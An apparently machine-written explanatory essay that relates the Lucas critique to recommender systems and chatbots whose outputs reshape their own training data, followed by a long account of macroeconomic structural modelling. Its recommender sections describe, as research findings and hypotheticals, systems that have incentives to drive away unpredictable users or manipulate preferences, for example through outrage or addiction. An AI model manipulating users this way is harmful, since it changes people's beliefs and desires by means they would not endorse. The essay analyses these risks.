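# The Lucas Critique and AI Systems That Reshape Their Own Training Data

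## What does it mean for a learned system to reshape its own training data?

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical models fitted to people's past behaviour can fail once a government changes its policy, because people adapt to the new one. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, describes a problem similar to one faced by AI systems that learn from their own users. A video service, for example, uses records of what people watched to choose what to show them. Those choices affect what people watch next, and the service uses the new records to train the next version of its software. Some of the behaviour that version learns from was therefore influenced by the earlier software.

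In machine learning, engineers build software without writing all its rules by hand. They take a large body of examples, called the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting program is called a model. In supervised learning, each example includes a right answer, such as whether a given person clicked on a given film, and training lowers the model's average error. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a number called the reward after each action instead of a right answer, and training makes better-rewarded actions more frequent. The training horizon is how far ahead rewards count. With a horizon of one step, only the immediate click counts, while a long horizon also counts clicks next month that today's choice helped bring about.

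Reinforcement learning trains a system to affect the world, as when a chess program learns to move the board towards a win. The standard theory of supervised learning instead assumes that the source of the data stays the same whatever the model predicts, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out. A supervised model that determines what people see violates that assumption as soon as it is used.

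A recommender system is software that picks and orders what each person sees, such as films, posts or products. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the ranking model on the social network X predicts a user's reactions from their likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes.

A large language model learns from text to write, translate or summarise more of it, and an assistant is such a model set up to answer people in conversation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools and interacts with its environment, for instance by creating files or acting on the web, to pursue goals with little or no human oversight. Developers can tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's judgements supply the reward, and they often keep gathering feedback after release to improve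 the system. A chatbot can therefore influence its own training data, as a news feed can.

Any of these systems, once running, is in effect a policy, meaning a rule that maps circumstances to actions. A central bank's rule for setting interest rates is a policy in the same sense.

### One turn of the loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) simulates a small platform with a thousand users and one video to recommend. Each user has some level of interest in the video, between 0 and 1. The platform cannot measure this interest directly. It only has data on the share of similar recommendations that the user clicked on in the past.

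The platform fits a model that predicts the chance of a click from this click history. It then puts the video among the top recommendations for everyone whose predicted chance exceeds one half. It records who clicks, adds the new records to the old ones and refits the model. It then repeats these steps with data that its earlier choices helped to produce.

Commercial systems can learn from the consequences of their own choices every day. *GenPage*, a system that assembles Netflix's homepage, resumes training each day from the previous day's saved version, using a mix of the latest day's data and a sample of older data. Less often, engineers run a much larger training pass over a long window of history. *GenPage* (2026) attributes this schedule to the need to keep the model current as tastes change and the catalogue grows. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes another production recommender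 that is retrained and redeployed daily.

The people in the loop also supply the answers that the system learns to reproduce. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix turns a language model into a recommender by rewriting members' histories as conversations. The model trains to reproduce the member's actual behaviour (a play, a thumbs-up, a title abandoned halfway) as the correct reply. A play counts as correct even if an earlier recommendation prompted it.

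### Three channels

A system's outputs can alter its data by three channels, and it is worth keeping them apart because they call for different remedies.

A learned system can reshape its training data by determining which responses anyone observes. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and a hiring system learns only about the candidates it hired. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that recommenders, similarly, get feedback only on items that the previous policy recommended. In *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) warn against reading a missing click as a dislike, since the user may never have seen the item.

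*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation with ten items, worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that trains on the resulting log without correction learns to choose each item in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. It therefore favours the mid-value items and picks the ten-point item no more often than the one-point item (10 × 1 against 1 × 10).

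The log is lopsided, but users' tastes have not changed. Engineers typically correct the log by giving each recorded reward more weight the less often the old policy showed the item. In the simulation, this correction recovers the best item. It requires the old policy to have shown every relevant item at least occasionally, and the corrected estimates can vary widely for items shown only a handful of times.

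Voice assistants have worked less well for non-native speakers. Pagan and colleagues observe that if those speakers give up on the product, new recordings come only from the people who remain, and the next model may serve those who left even worse. On their simulated platform, users who received no recommendation could leave. One group liked the video less on average than the other, and over 10,000 steps that group shrank from 504 people to 89. The size of the decline depends heavily on the simulation's design, because each departing user's replacement came from either group in proportion to its current share of the platform. But the mechanism can change the makeup of the population without any individual changing their mind.

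**What people believe, want or do.** In another run of the same simulation, recommendations pulled users' interest towards the content on offer. Users whose interest began above the halfway mark saw the video and became more interested, while those below it became less interested, so the users split into two groups. The simulation again assumes this pull, so it doesn't show how strong the pull is on real platforms. Some laboratory evidence supports the general idea. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before. Behaviour can also change when tastes don't. For example, when a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

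The people behind the data change only when users leave or change their minds or behavior. The reweighting described above doesn't correct for these changes. It can estimate what today's users think of a rarely shown item, but it can't bring back the users who left or estimate what the remaining users would have wanted after a year of different recommendations.

It is also hard to tell the three apart from the platform's own figures. If an outlet publishes inflammatory stories and its moderate readers leave while its most partisan readers stay, predictions of what the audience will click may well get better. As Krueger and colleagues point out, this looks to the operator like an improved model, but the model only fits the remaining readers better.

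Krueger and colleagues call the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data a system receives that the system's own outputs caused. A crash predictor trained on summer driving will receive unfamiliar data when it snows, but this shift is not auto-induced because the predictor's outputs did not cause the snow. The definition also covers a lopsided log, though the cases they work with are changes in the user base and in users' interests.

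### Fitted relations and models of causes

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, complain that common recommender designs treat each viewer's preferences as fixed. They offer a toy model of a viewer who gets bored, and it shows in miniature why past data can mislead. It has two equations:

- attention tomorrow = 0.5 × attention today + quality of today's video
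- watch time today = quality of today's video × attention today

Suppose the service has long shown videos of about quality 1. Attention settles at 2, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. An analyst who compares watch time with quality day by day will find roughly two units of watching for each unit of quality. This is a reduced-form relation, a statistical relation fitted to data produced under past policies, with no account of why people behave as they do. It describes those data well.

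Now the service permanently cuts quality to 0.5, perhaps to save money. The analyst's relation predicts a watch time of 1, which is right on the first day. But the lower quality replenishes the viewer's attention less than before, so watch time falls to 0.75 the next day, then to about 0.63, and levels off at 0.5, half of the forecast. The analyst's statistics were correct, but the factor of two was the viewer's attention span under the old policy, and the new policy changed it.

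The two equations together predict the whole decline correctly. They form a structural model, meaning a model of the causes of behaviour, built to predict behaviour under policies nobody has tried. Its advantage depends on the equations staying the same when the policy changes. If poor videos also made attention fade faster, the 0.5 in the first line would change and the structural model's predictions would be wrong too. We can't rule this out from the old records.

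### Influence, incentive and manipulation

A system's influence on its users, meaning its effect on what they believe, want or do, can be good or bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, the driver brakes and the predicted crash never happens, so the system has changed its own data and made its own forecast false, as it was meant to. A news recommender that leaves its readers better informed has also changed their beliefs, and few people would want it to stop.

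A system has an influence incentive when it scores higher by changing its users than by leaving them as they would otherwise be. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy would do better by driving the less predictable users away or by making them more predictable. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that no recommender can get a person addicted in a single step. One trained to maximise engagement over a horizon of many steps has more opportunity to do so.

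A system can have such an incentive and never act on it because it lacks the data, capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues ran experiments on what determines whether a system acts on the incentive. A system can also change people as a side effect, even if nothing in its score rewards the change. Removing the incentive does not mean rewarding the system for keeping people exactly as they are, which would be a strange goal because people also change their minds when they hear a good argument.

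Manipulation is influence that serves the system's objective by means the person would not endorse. The collision warning is not manipulation, since a driver who understood exactly how it worked would still want it. A recommender that keeps someone watching a long series because they have already spent ten hours on it, and not because they enjoy it, is much more likely to be manipulating them.

Carroll and colleagues find no agreed definition of manipulation. They sort the existing definitions by four criteria: whether the system has an incentive, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert and whether it does harm. Some definitions omit one or more of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, emphasises the person's lack of full awareness or understanding and does not require harm. Harm is also a difficult criterion to apply. Making organ donation the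 default on a form raises registrations by relying on people's inertia, and people disagree about whether that is a wrong, a kindness or both. Intent need not imply a mind. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending an effect if one can understand its behaviour as the product of some reasoning or planning about how that effect bears on its objective.

### Two questions

Lucas's critique is about whether anyone can predict, before a company switches on a new system, how it will affect the people who use it. That question is easy to confuse with whether the system will have an incentive to change those people to improve its own score, which is the concern in much of the worry about manipulative AI.

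Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well once predictions affect outcomes: learning, which means fitting people as they currently are, and steering, which means changing them so that the predictions come true. A lower error rate can result from either.

The bored viewer shows that the questions can have different answers. Someone who has the two equations can foresee the slump in watch time and decide against the cut in quality. But a system trained to maximise total watch time could use the same equations to work out how to raise the viewer's attention today so that they watch more tomorrow. In this toy world, it would do that by showing better videos, which the viewer would not object to. If we changed the first equation so that outrage restored attention faster than quality does, the model would be just as accurate, but the best plan for increasing watch time would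 be one the viewer might well object to. Lucas was writing about governments, so he did not need to ask whether a correct model of how people respond can ever remove a system's reason to manipulate them, or only makes its predictions better.

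## What did Lucas show about models fitted to past behaviour?

Economists knew long before Lucas that a relation can fit the past closely and still be a bad guide to policy. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) compared such a relation to a table that a driver might make by testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the gas pedal. The table is accurate enough for holding a chosen speed on that road. But nobody could learn from it how a car works, and it may become wrong as soon as any working part changes.

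Haavelmo said that a relation like this has little autonomy, because it holds only while many other things stay as they are. The laws of friction have much more, since they describe one part of the mechanism whatever happens in the rest. He took the term "autonomy" from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. According to Hoover (2012), *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought*, many economists regard Haavelmo's work as the modern foundation of econometrics, the statistical study of economic data.

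Haavelmo also gave a policy example in which higher interest rates discourage borrowing and encourage saving, and prices rise whenever banks lend more than they take in as deposits. Suppose that for some years the banks habitually raise the rate when lending exceeds deposits and lower it when deposits exceed lending. In those years prices rise exactly when the interest rate rises. A statistician who plots one against the other will find an excellent fit, and may wrongly conclude that raising the rate pushes prices up. In this model, if the banks raised the rate for some other reason, prices would rise more slowly or fall. The fit comes from the banks' habit, so it lasts only while they keep to it.

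Haavelmo knew of no formal method for telling which of two well-fitting relations would survive a change of policy. He called the search for autonomous relations an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge.

In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) recounts Jacob Marschak's 1953 insight that many policy questions require only some combination of a structural model's parameters that stays the same under the policy, rather than the full model. Economists can often estimate this combination more easily than the individual parameters.

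The bored viewer's attention settles at twice the quality of the videos when that quality is constant. A service that only wants to predict where watch time will settle after a permanent cut in quality can use the factor of two without knowing where it comes from. A viewer who carried over three quarters of yesterday's attention instead of half, but gave quality half as much weight, would have the same factor. These two viewers would behave differently if the service alternated good weeks with bad ones, so it would then need to know which one it had.

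In the 1960s the Phillips curve was the economic relation that mattered most to governments. A. W. Phillips had published a study in 1958 showing that wages in Britain from 1861 to 1957 tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. The large forecasting models of the American economy came to include a version of this trade-off. Taken as a set of policy options, it implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

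Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last. Once people expect inflation, they build it into their wages and prices, and unemployment goes back to where it was. Model builders tested this objection by running simulations on their own models, and the results uniformly contradicted Friedman and Phelps. Lucas thought these tests were irrelevant because the models assumed what Friedman and Phelps had denied.

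### The equation Lucas attacked

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, begins with the framework that nearly all quantitative policy advice then used. In words, it has one equation:

- next state of the economy = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

F is the form of the equation. θ (theta) is a list of numbers that economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that people spend. To compare two policies, an economist puts each into the equation and calculates the predicted results. The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same under both policies.

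Lucas argued that it generally won't. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions, which depend on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy. He proposed two equations instead:

- policy = G(present state, λ, chance)
- next state of the economy = F(present state, policy, θ(λ), chance)

λ (lambda) describes the rule that the government follows, and θ(λ) means that people's behaviour depends on that rule. An economist who wants to evaluate a new policy therefore has to learn how θ varies with λ. A single value of θ from the old days isn't enough.

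Lucas also noticed that professional forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, often refitted their equations, and adjusted their forecasts when recent ones had missed in the same direction. He thought this was sensible and expected the forecasts to improve further. But a model that tracks the economy through constant adjustment does not explain why its parameters drift. Its accuracy over the next few quarters is not evidence that it can predict the effects of an untried policy.

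### When the intercept moves

The output gap is the percentage by which an economy's output exceeds its normal level. Suppose that

- output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Lucas explains why an economy might work like this. A producer sees the price of its own goods rise but can't immediately tell whether customers want more of them or all prices are going up. Extra production is worthwhile only in the first case, so the producer hedges by expanding a little. Unexpected inflation therefore raises output for a while, but expected inflation has no effect on output.

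Now say that inflation has bounced unpredictably around 2% for years, and people expect 2%. In a year of 3% inflation the gap is 0.5, and in a year of 1% it is −0.5. An economist who fits a line to these years by regression, the standard method, will find

- output gap = −1 + 0.5 × inflation

The line fits perfectly. It is a reduced-form relation because it leaves out expectations. A government that uses it to consider raising inflation to 6% will conclude that it can keep output 2% above normal, a gap of 2, for as long as it likes. If the change surprises people, the gap in the first year is indeed 2, because 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. Once people expect 6%, the average gap is 0.

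The economist's line had the right slope but the wrong intercept for the new policy. The intercept was −0.5 × 2 = −1 under the old policy and is −0.5 × 6 = −3 under the new one. More data from the old years would only have made the economist more confident of the −1. Lucas remarked that the Phillips curves of his day had done about as well, roughly predicting the first phase of the inflation then under way but missing the shift that followed.

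The example relies on rational expectations, an idea introduced earlier by the economist John Muth. It assumes that people's forecasts match what the model itself implies, including the policy in force. People come to expect 6% inflation because the policy delivers 6% on average. They can still be surprised when inflation comes in at 5% or 7%. The assumption excludes only mistakes that people could have corrected, such as expecting 2% year after year while inflation averages 6%. Lucas denied that it means people can work out the government's rule overnight. He made the more modest claim that outsiders can predict people's responses only when the outsiders and those people see the policy in the same way.

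### When the slope moves too

A forecaster could correct the first example by updating the intercept every year, but the slope can change too. In Lucas's model, the slope depends on how often a price rise is general. Suppose producers raise output by 1% for each 1% by which they believe their own price has risen relative to others. If general and relative price movements have the same variance, producers attribute half of any surprise to each, and the slope is 0.5. If the variance of general price movements triples, only a quarter of a typical surprise reflects demand for the producer's own goods, and the slope falls to 0.25. A government that tries to exploit the trade-off with erratic bursts of inflation will therefore weaken it.

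Household spending shows the same thing with simpler arithmetic. Consider a household that spends its permanent income, which is the constant yearly amount worth as much today as all the income it expects. When its income rises unexpectedly, a fraction ρ (rho) of the rise carries over to the next year, the same fraction of that to the year after, and so on. With ρ at 0.5, an extra 100 this year brings an expected 50 next year and 25 the year after. With ρ at 0.9 it brings 90 and then 81. If r is the interest rate, then:

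- value today of one extra unit and what follows from it = 1 + ρ/(1 + r) + ρ²/(1 + r)² + … = (1 + r)/(1 + r − ρ)
- constant yearly amount that one unit of value today will pay for = r/(1 + r)
- spending out of each extra unit = the product of the two = r/(1 + r − ρ)

With r at 0.05, the household spends 0.09 of each extra unit when ρ is 0.5, and 0.33 when ρ is 0.9.

An economist who studies this household while ρ is 0.5 will find that it spends 9 out of every extra 100. Suppose the government then replaces one-off payments with support that tapers off over many years, and ρ rises to 0.9. The old coefficient still predicts 9, but the household now spends 33. Its tastes and its way of deciding are the same as before, but it spends more because it has noticed that increases in income now last longer.

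Lucas's own consumption examples use a more complicated pattern of income. If a household knows that a constant supplement to its income is permanent, it immediately raises its spending to the new level, but the fitted equation predicts a gradual rise over the years. Lucas showed that if the supplement grows steadily instead, the forecast generally stays wrong by a fixed proportion, no matter how much time passes.

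Lucas also estimated how large the error could be for a real policy. The American investment tax credit refunded firms part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effects in 1967, implicitly assuming that firms treat any tax change as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is temporary, and it works because firms hurry to buy before it ends.

A machine that costs 100 illustrates Lucas's numbers. Borrowing costs 14% a year and the machine loses 15% of its value each year, so using it for a year costs 29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to 90 and the yearly cost to 26.1, a saving of 2.9. If credits instead last one year and come after gaps of five years on average, a firm that buys during the credit pays 90, or 102.6 with interest. A year later the price of a new machine is back to 100 and the firm's machine is worth 85, so its cost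 for the year is 17.6. In a year without the credit the cost is 30.7, slightly more than 29, because a credit might arrive the next year and lower the machine's resale value. The difference between 30.7 and 17.6 is 13.1, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. If the credit is available every other year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to lower the ratio somewhat.

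### Deep parameters

The household's 0.09 depends partly on the household and partly on the income that policy gives it. To separate the two, economists after Lucas used the term "deep parameter" for a quantity in a structural model that is assumed not to change when policy does, typically one describing preferences or technology. In Lucas's version of the spending example, the household's patience replaces the interest rate r. Patience, unlike the 0.09, is a standard example of a deep parameter. In the inflation example, producers' willingness to shift work from one year to another is a deep parameter, but the 0.5 is not, because it also depends on how erratic prices are.

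If patience stays the same, the economist can calculate the new spending coefficient, c, before a policy changes ρ in the income equation. Someone who estimated the two equations separately could get any pair of values for ρ and c, but rational expectations require c to equal r/(1 + r − ρ). This is a cross-equation restriction, meaning that a number in one equation fixes a number in another. It also makes the model testable. If r is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5, c should be about 0.09, so a household that spends 0.2 of each extra unit of income is not behaving as the model requires. Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* describes how Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent built a research programme in the early 1980s on estimating equations under such restrictions.

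The word "assumed" in the definition matters because there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters, as Rust warns in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*. Heckman (1999) reports in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that economic data had yielded few stable parameters by the end of the twentieth century.

### What Lucas did and did not claim

Lucas described his paper as elaborating a single syllogism. Econometric models consist of people's best decision rules, and those rules change systematically when the conditions people face change, so any change in policy will systematically change the models. He concluded that economists could not validly use the models of his day to compare policies, however well those models had forecast.

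Lucas thought the problem only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasting. One such case was an income-tax surcharge announced as temporary, which would immediately disturb the relation between spending and after-tax income because people would barely cut their spending. He claimed little originality, crediting Friedman, Muth and Frank Knight and saying that the founders of econometrics, including Marschak, had anticipated most of his criticisms.

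Lucas thought his remedy might let economists predict the effects of a rule that the government announces and people understand, but he doubted that any conceivable model could predict the effects of a series of surprise measures with no pattern. A government that wanted to forecast how its citizens would respond would therefore have to tell them its rule. Recommender systems are a hard case by that standard, because few users could state the rule that determines what they see.

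Many people know a similar idea as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its original form, the law is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, explains that such regularities can be genuine and still depend on the institutions of the period the data cover. The catchier version, about a measure that becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as the blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, call the Lucas critique a closely related formulation. Lucas adds a reason for the collapse and, when the model is right, a way to calculate the relation that will replace the old one. His argument also applies when nobody is trying to exploit the regularity. If a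 pension reform unrelated to managing demand raises ρ, the 0.09 still changes.

### Stagflation and the two readings of Lucas

The critique became famous partly because of its timing. Lucas had set out the argument by 1973, and in the following years the United States and other countries experienced stagflation, a combination of high inflation and high unemployment that is inconsistent with a stable Phillips curve. Sergi quotes Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who argued in 1977 that attempts to stabilise the economy had made it less stable because policymakers ignored how their own rules changed people's decisions.

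The inflation example explains why 6% inflation stops raising output above normal, but not why output fell below normal in the 1970s, since the average gap settles at 0. Something else must have lowered it, and the decade's oil price rises are an obvious candidate because they raised prices and cut production at the same time. They would also have shifted any fitted Phillips curve, even if people had kept forming expectations in the same way. Stagflation therefore showed, as Friedman and Phelps had argued, that the curve didn't offer a fixed trade-off, but it didn't show how much of the shift came from the mechanism Lucas described. Many Keynesian economists, whose models he was attacking, looked for the cause elsewhere.

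Economists disagreed about what Lucas had shown, and Sergi traces two readings that took shape in the early 1980s. Kydland and Prescott took the critique as a theoretical point. They thought a model built up from individuals' choices was safe for policy analysis because its parameters describe preferences and technology, which policy doesn't change. They took values for these parameters from other research and did not directly check whether they had stayed stable when policy changed. Keynesians and some specialists in economic statistics took the critique as an empirical claim. They thought a crude equation might prove stable even where an elegant model of individual choice did not, and that the only way to find out was to compare estimates from before and after a policy change. Economists soon ran such tests, with mixed results.

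Lucas's writings support both readings. His 1976 paper contains no statistical tests, but he insisted in a 1981 letter that its three worked examples counted as empirical evidence. He and Sargent also wrote in 1979 that whether a model is structural is an empirical question, and he repeated the point two years later. The empirical reading seems better, because the syllogism establishes that fitted numbers can change when policy does, but not that they change much in any given case or that the numbers economists call deep stay the same.

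Lucas described economics in 2004 as taking people's preferences as given and explaining their behaviour by the situations they are in (quoted in Galbács 2021, *Lucasian Microfoundations as a Form of Structural Realism*). That assumption is reasonable for a tax credit, which changes what a machine costs but not the firm's aims. It is much less reasonable for a recommender that may change the user preferences a structural model holds fixed.

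## Did structural models solve the problem in macroeconomics?

To apply Lucas's remedy, an economist has to model what people want, what firms can produce and how everyone forecasts the future. The economist then has to estimate the deep parameters and recalculate what people would choose under the new policy. One formula was enough to do this for a single household's spending. A whole economy is harder because one household's spending is another's income, and everyone's saving affects the interest rate they all face.

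Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models deal with these connections. "Dynamic" means that the people in the model plan ahead, "stochastic" that random shocks hit them, and "general equilibrium" that wages, prices and interest rates settle where everyone's plans fit together. Kydland and Prescott built an early DSGE model in 1982. Economists later added prices and wages that adjust slowly, so that a central bank's interest rate can affect output. By 2007 the Federal Reserve Board, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain were estimating DSGE models, according to *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2008).

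Many of these models have a single household that stands for all the others. It chooses how much to consume, work and save. Schorfheide (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, writes out its problem, and if we set one of his parameters to 1 for simplicity, the household's choice of hours is

- hours worked = B² × (1 − tax rate) × wage ÷ consumption

B measures the household's willingness to work, and it is meant to be a deep parameter. Suppose the government raises the tax rate from 20% to 40%. The household now keeps 60 of every 100 it earns instead of 80, so it would work a quarter less if its wage and consumption stayed the same. But scarcer labour pushes the wage up, and the household, now poorer, consumes less, which makes it want to work more. A DSGE model has an equation for each of these responses, and the economist solves them together.

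Schorfheide estimates a version with 27 parameters. They include the household's patience, the cost of installing new equipment, the share of firms that cannot reset their prices in a given quarter, and the size and persistence of various shocks. Four of them describe the central bank's rule for setting interest rates. To try out a new rule, an economist changes those four and keeps the rest fixed.

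Central banks have made strong claims for this procedure. Sergi quotes a 2012 Bank of Israel report that describes the bank's model as "immune" to the Lucas critique because it starts from individual choices.

### Sims and the coffee frost

Economists have to estimate a structural model before they can solve it again, and *Macroeconomics and Reality* (Sims, 1980) argued that they had no believable way to do this for the large models of the time. For example, records of the price and quantity of coffee show only where supply and demand met. To separate the two, an economist needs something that shifts one but not the other. A frost in Brazil ruins the crop without changing Americans' taste for coffee, but Americans who read about the frost may stock up before the price rises, in which case the frost shifts demand too.

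The large models relied on many assumptions of this sort. One model, which the Federal Reserve had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treated over 90 variables as determined outside the economy, including government spending and one of the Federal Reserve's own interest rates, although both plainly respond to economic conditions. Sims thought that modellers had treated many such variables this way by default, because explaining them would have been too much work. He called the resulting claims "incredible", meaning that they could not be believed.

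Rational expectations offered a partial solution, because it lets an economist assume that the frost affects American demand only through the best available forecast of the coffee price. Sims thought this assumption created a worse problem. If a firm must decide on its hiring one period ahead and its forecast of demand never changes, it always hires the same number of people, and an economist can't learn from its records what it would do if the forecast changed. To learn how people respond to expectations, an economist needs data in which expectations varied in a rich enough pattern.

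Sims's alternative was the vector autoregression, which predicts each variable in a system from the past values of all of them. His own model had six variables. Cooley and LeRoy explain in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics* that prior knowledge guides only the choice of variables and how far back to look. A vector autoregression is therefore a reduced-form relation, the kind Lucas had warned about.

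Sims conceded that choosing between policy rules requires a model with realistic expectations, but he denied that policymakers spend much of their time on such choices. Mostly they have settled aims that the public roughly understands, and have to decide what to do this quarter. A forecasting model fitted to past data can help with that, because nobody is proposing to change the rule. Sims gave the example of a sales tax. If a market has never had one, an economist needs to know supply and demand separately to predict its effect. But if the tax has gone up and down for years for reasons unrelated to the market, past data already show the effect of changing it.

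This is a good defence of policy that stays within familiar bounds, though it leaves open how to tell when a government has left them. Sims (1986) argued that any model used for decisions, including his own, needs some assumptions about what causes what, and that vector autoregressions at least allow economists to measure how uncertain those assumptions are.

### Too small to matter?

Many Keynesians accepted Lucas's logic but reasonably doubted its practical importance. If the reform in the household example had raised ρ, the persistence of income gains, from 0.5 to only 0.55 instead of 0.9, spending out of an extra 100 would have risen from 9 to 10 instead of 33. An economist who kept using the old number would have made an error, but one too small for most people to notice.

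Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, point out that a model with backward-looking expectations can still work after a policy change if the change is too small to alter people's circumstances much, or if people really do forecast inflation by a rule of thumb and fail to revise it. A structural model can break down if it gets people's aims or their way of forecasting wrong. Estrella and Fuhrer cite a 1995 survey in which Neil Ericsson and John Irons had trouble finding careful formal tests of the critique's practical importance for any type of model.

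Estrella and Fuhrer ran such a test on American data from 1966 to 1997. Paul Volcker took over the Federal Reserve in 1979 and changed how it operated. An interest-rate rule fitted to the years before October 1979 had a typical error of 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 afterwards. One of their two formal tests also detected a break at that point, but the other did not.

Estrella and Fuhrer then compared three small models of inflation and output. In the backward-looking model, both depend on their own past values, and output also depends on past interest rates. In the forward-looking model, which other economists had derived from people's optimal choices, both depend on what people expect to happen next. The third model was a variant of the forward-looking one that allowed shocks to persist for several quarters. For each model, they compared the fit of a version whose parameters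 could differ before and after a policy change with that of a version whose parameters had to stay the same. The interest-rate rule could change in both versions. The table gives the probability of a gap in fit at least as large as the one they found if the parameters had stayed the same, so a small number is evidence that the parameters changed.

| Model | 1966–79 against 1979–82 | 1966–79 against 1979–87 | 1966–79 against 1979–97 |
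|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Forward-looking | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.049 | 0.044 | 0.0015 |

The models designed to withstand a change of policy did worse than the one that should have failed according to Lucas's argument. All of the instability in the plain forward-looking model came from its intercepts, as in Lucas's first inflation example.

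The result is weaker than it looks in the table. The plain forward-looking model fitted so badly that its predictions of inflation moved in the opposite direction to actual inflation, even in the years used to estimate it, so its failure is little evidence about better forward-looking models. For the variant with persistent shocks, the 0.0015 rises to 0.11 once Estrella and Fuhrer allow for the small sample. When they searched for the most likely date of a break instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model failed as well, with a probability of about 0.02. They concluded that none of the three models had been stable over the whole period. The backward-looking model did somewhat better than the others, which is enough to show that deriving a model from optimal choices doesn't guarantee stability.

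### Letting the deep parameters drift

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez ran a more ambitious test, using the kind of model that central banks had adopted. They estimated it on American data from 1955 to 2000 and let a parameter drift from quarter to quarter instead of splitting the period in two. The people in their model know that the parameter drifts and take this into account.

They first applied this to the Federal Reserve's response to inflation. The response was weak until the early 1970s and rose steeply after Volcker's appointment. Other economists had found the same, and one explanation, which Thomas Sargent has explored, is that the Federal Reserve changed its mind about how the economy works. DSGE models are meant to allow for changes in policy, so this finding did not count against them.

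The price-setting parameters were harder to defend as deep parameters. The model uses an assumption from the economist Guillermo Calvo that in each quarter a fixed share of firms, chosen at random, cannot reconsider their prices. When Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let the share vary over time, they found that firms reconsidered their prices more often when inflation was rising and less often when it was falling. Higher inflation gives firms more reason to reconsider, since a price left unchanged for a year falls 10% behind when inflation is 10%, but only 2% behind when inflation is 2%. The share therefore depends on firms' decisions, and a central bank that lets inflation rise will change it, although economists had treated it as a deep parameter that policy does not affect.

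Parameter estimates can also drift because a model has left something out. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez show this with an invented economy in which everyone lives for two periods and is equally patient. If an economist mistakenly models it as a single household that lives forever, the household's estimated patience will change when the birth rate changes, even though patience is a deep parameter and people's actual patience stays the same.

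Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, gives a general reason why estimates of structural parameters change when policy does. If a model is exactly right, estimates from before and after a policy change will both approach the true values, given enough data. But estimates from an approximate model approach whatever values make it fit best, and those will usually be different once policy has changed the data. He adds that nothing about preferences or technology prevents this. Since every DSGE model is an approximation, economists can at most hope that the estimates won't move much.

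Cogley was still not convinced that the price-setting parameters had moved. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez let only one parameter drift at a time, because letting more drift would have taken too much computing. The Federal Reserve's rule therefore stayed fixed whenever a price-setting parameter could drift, so a change in the rule could show up in the estimates only as a change in price-setting. Cogley and Argia Sbordone had used a model in which the long-run trend of inflation drifts but firms' price-setting parameters do not. Its inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of an unrestricted vector autoregression, and they found no good evidence that the price-setting parameters had changed.

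The two pairs of economists disagreed widely even about the size of the parameter. With everything held constant, Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated that about 91% of firms cannot reconsider their prices in a given quarter. Cogley and Sbordone estimated about 60%. The models differ in other ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that each estimate depends partly on the model used to produce it.

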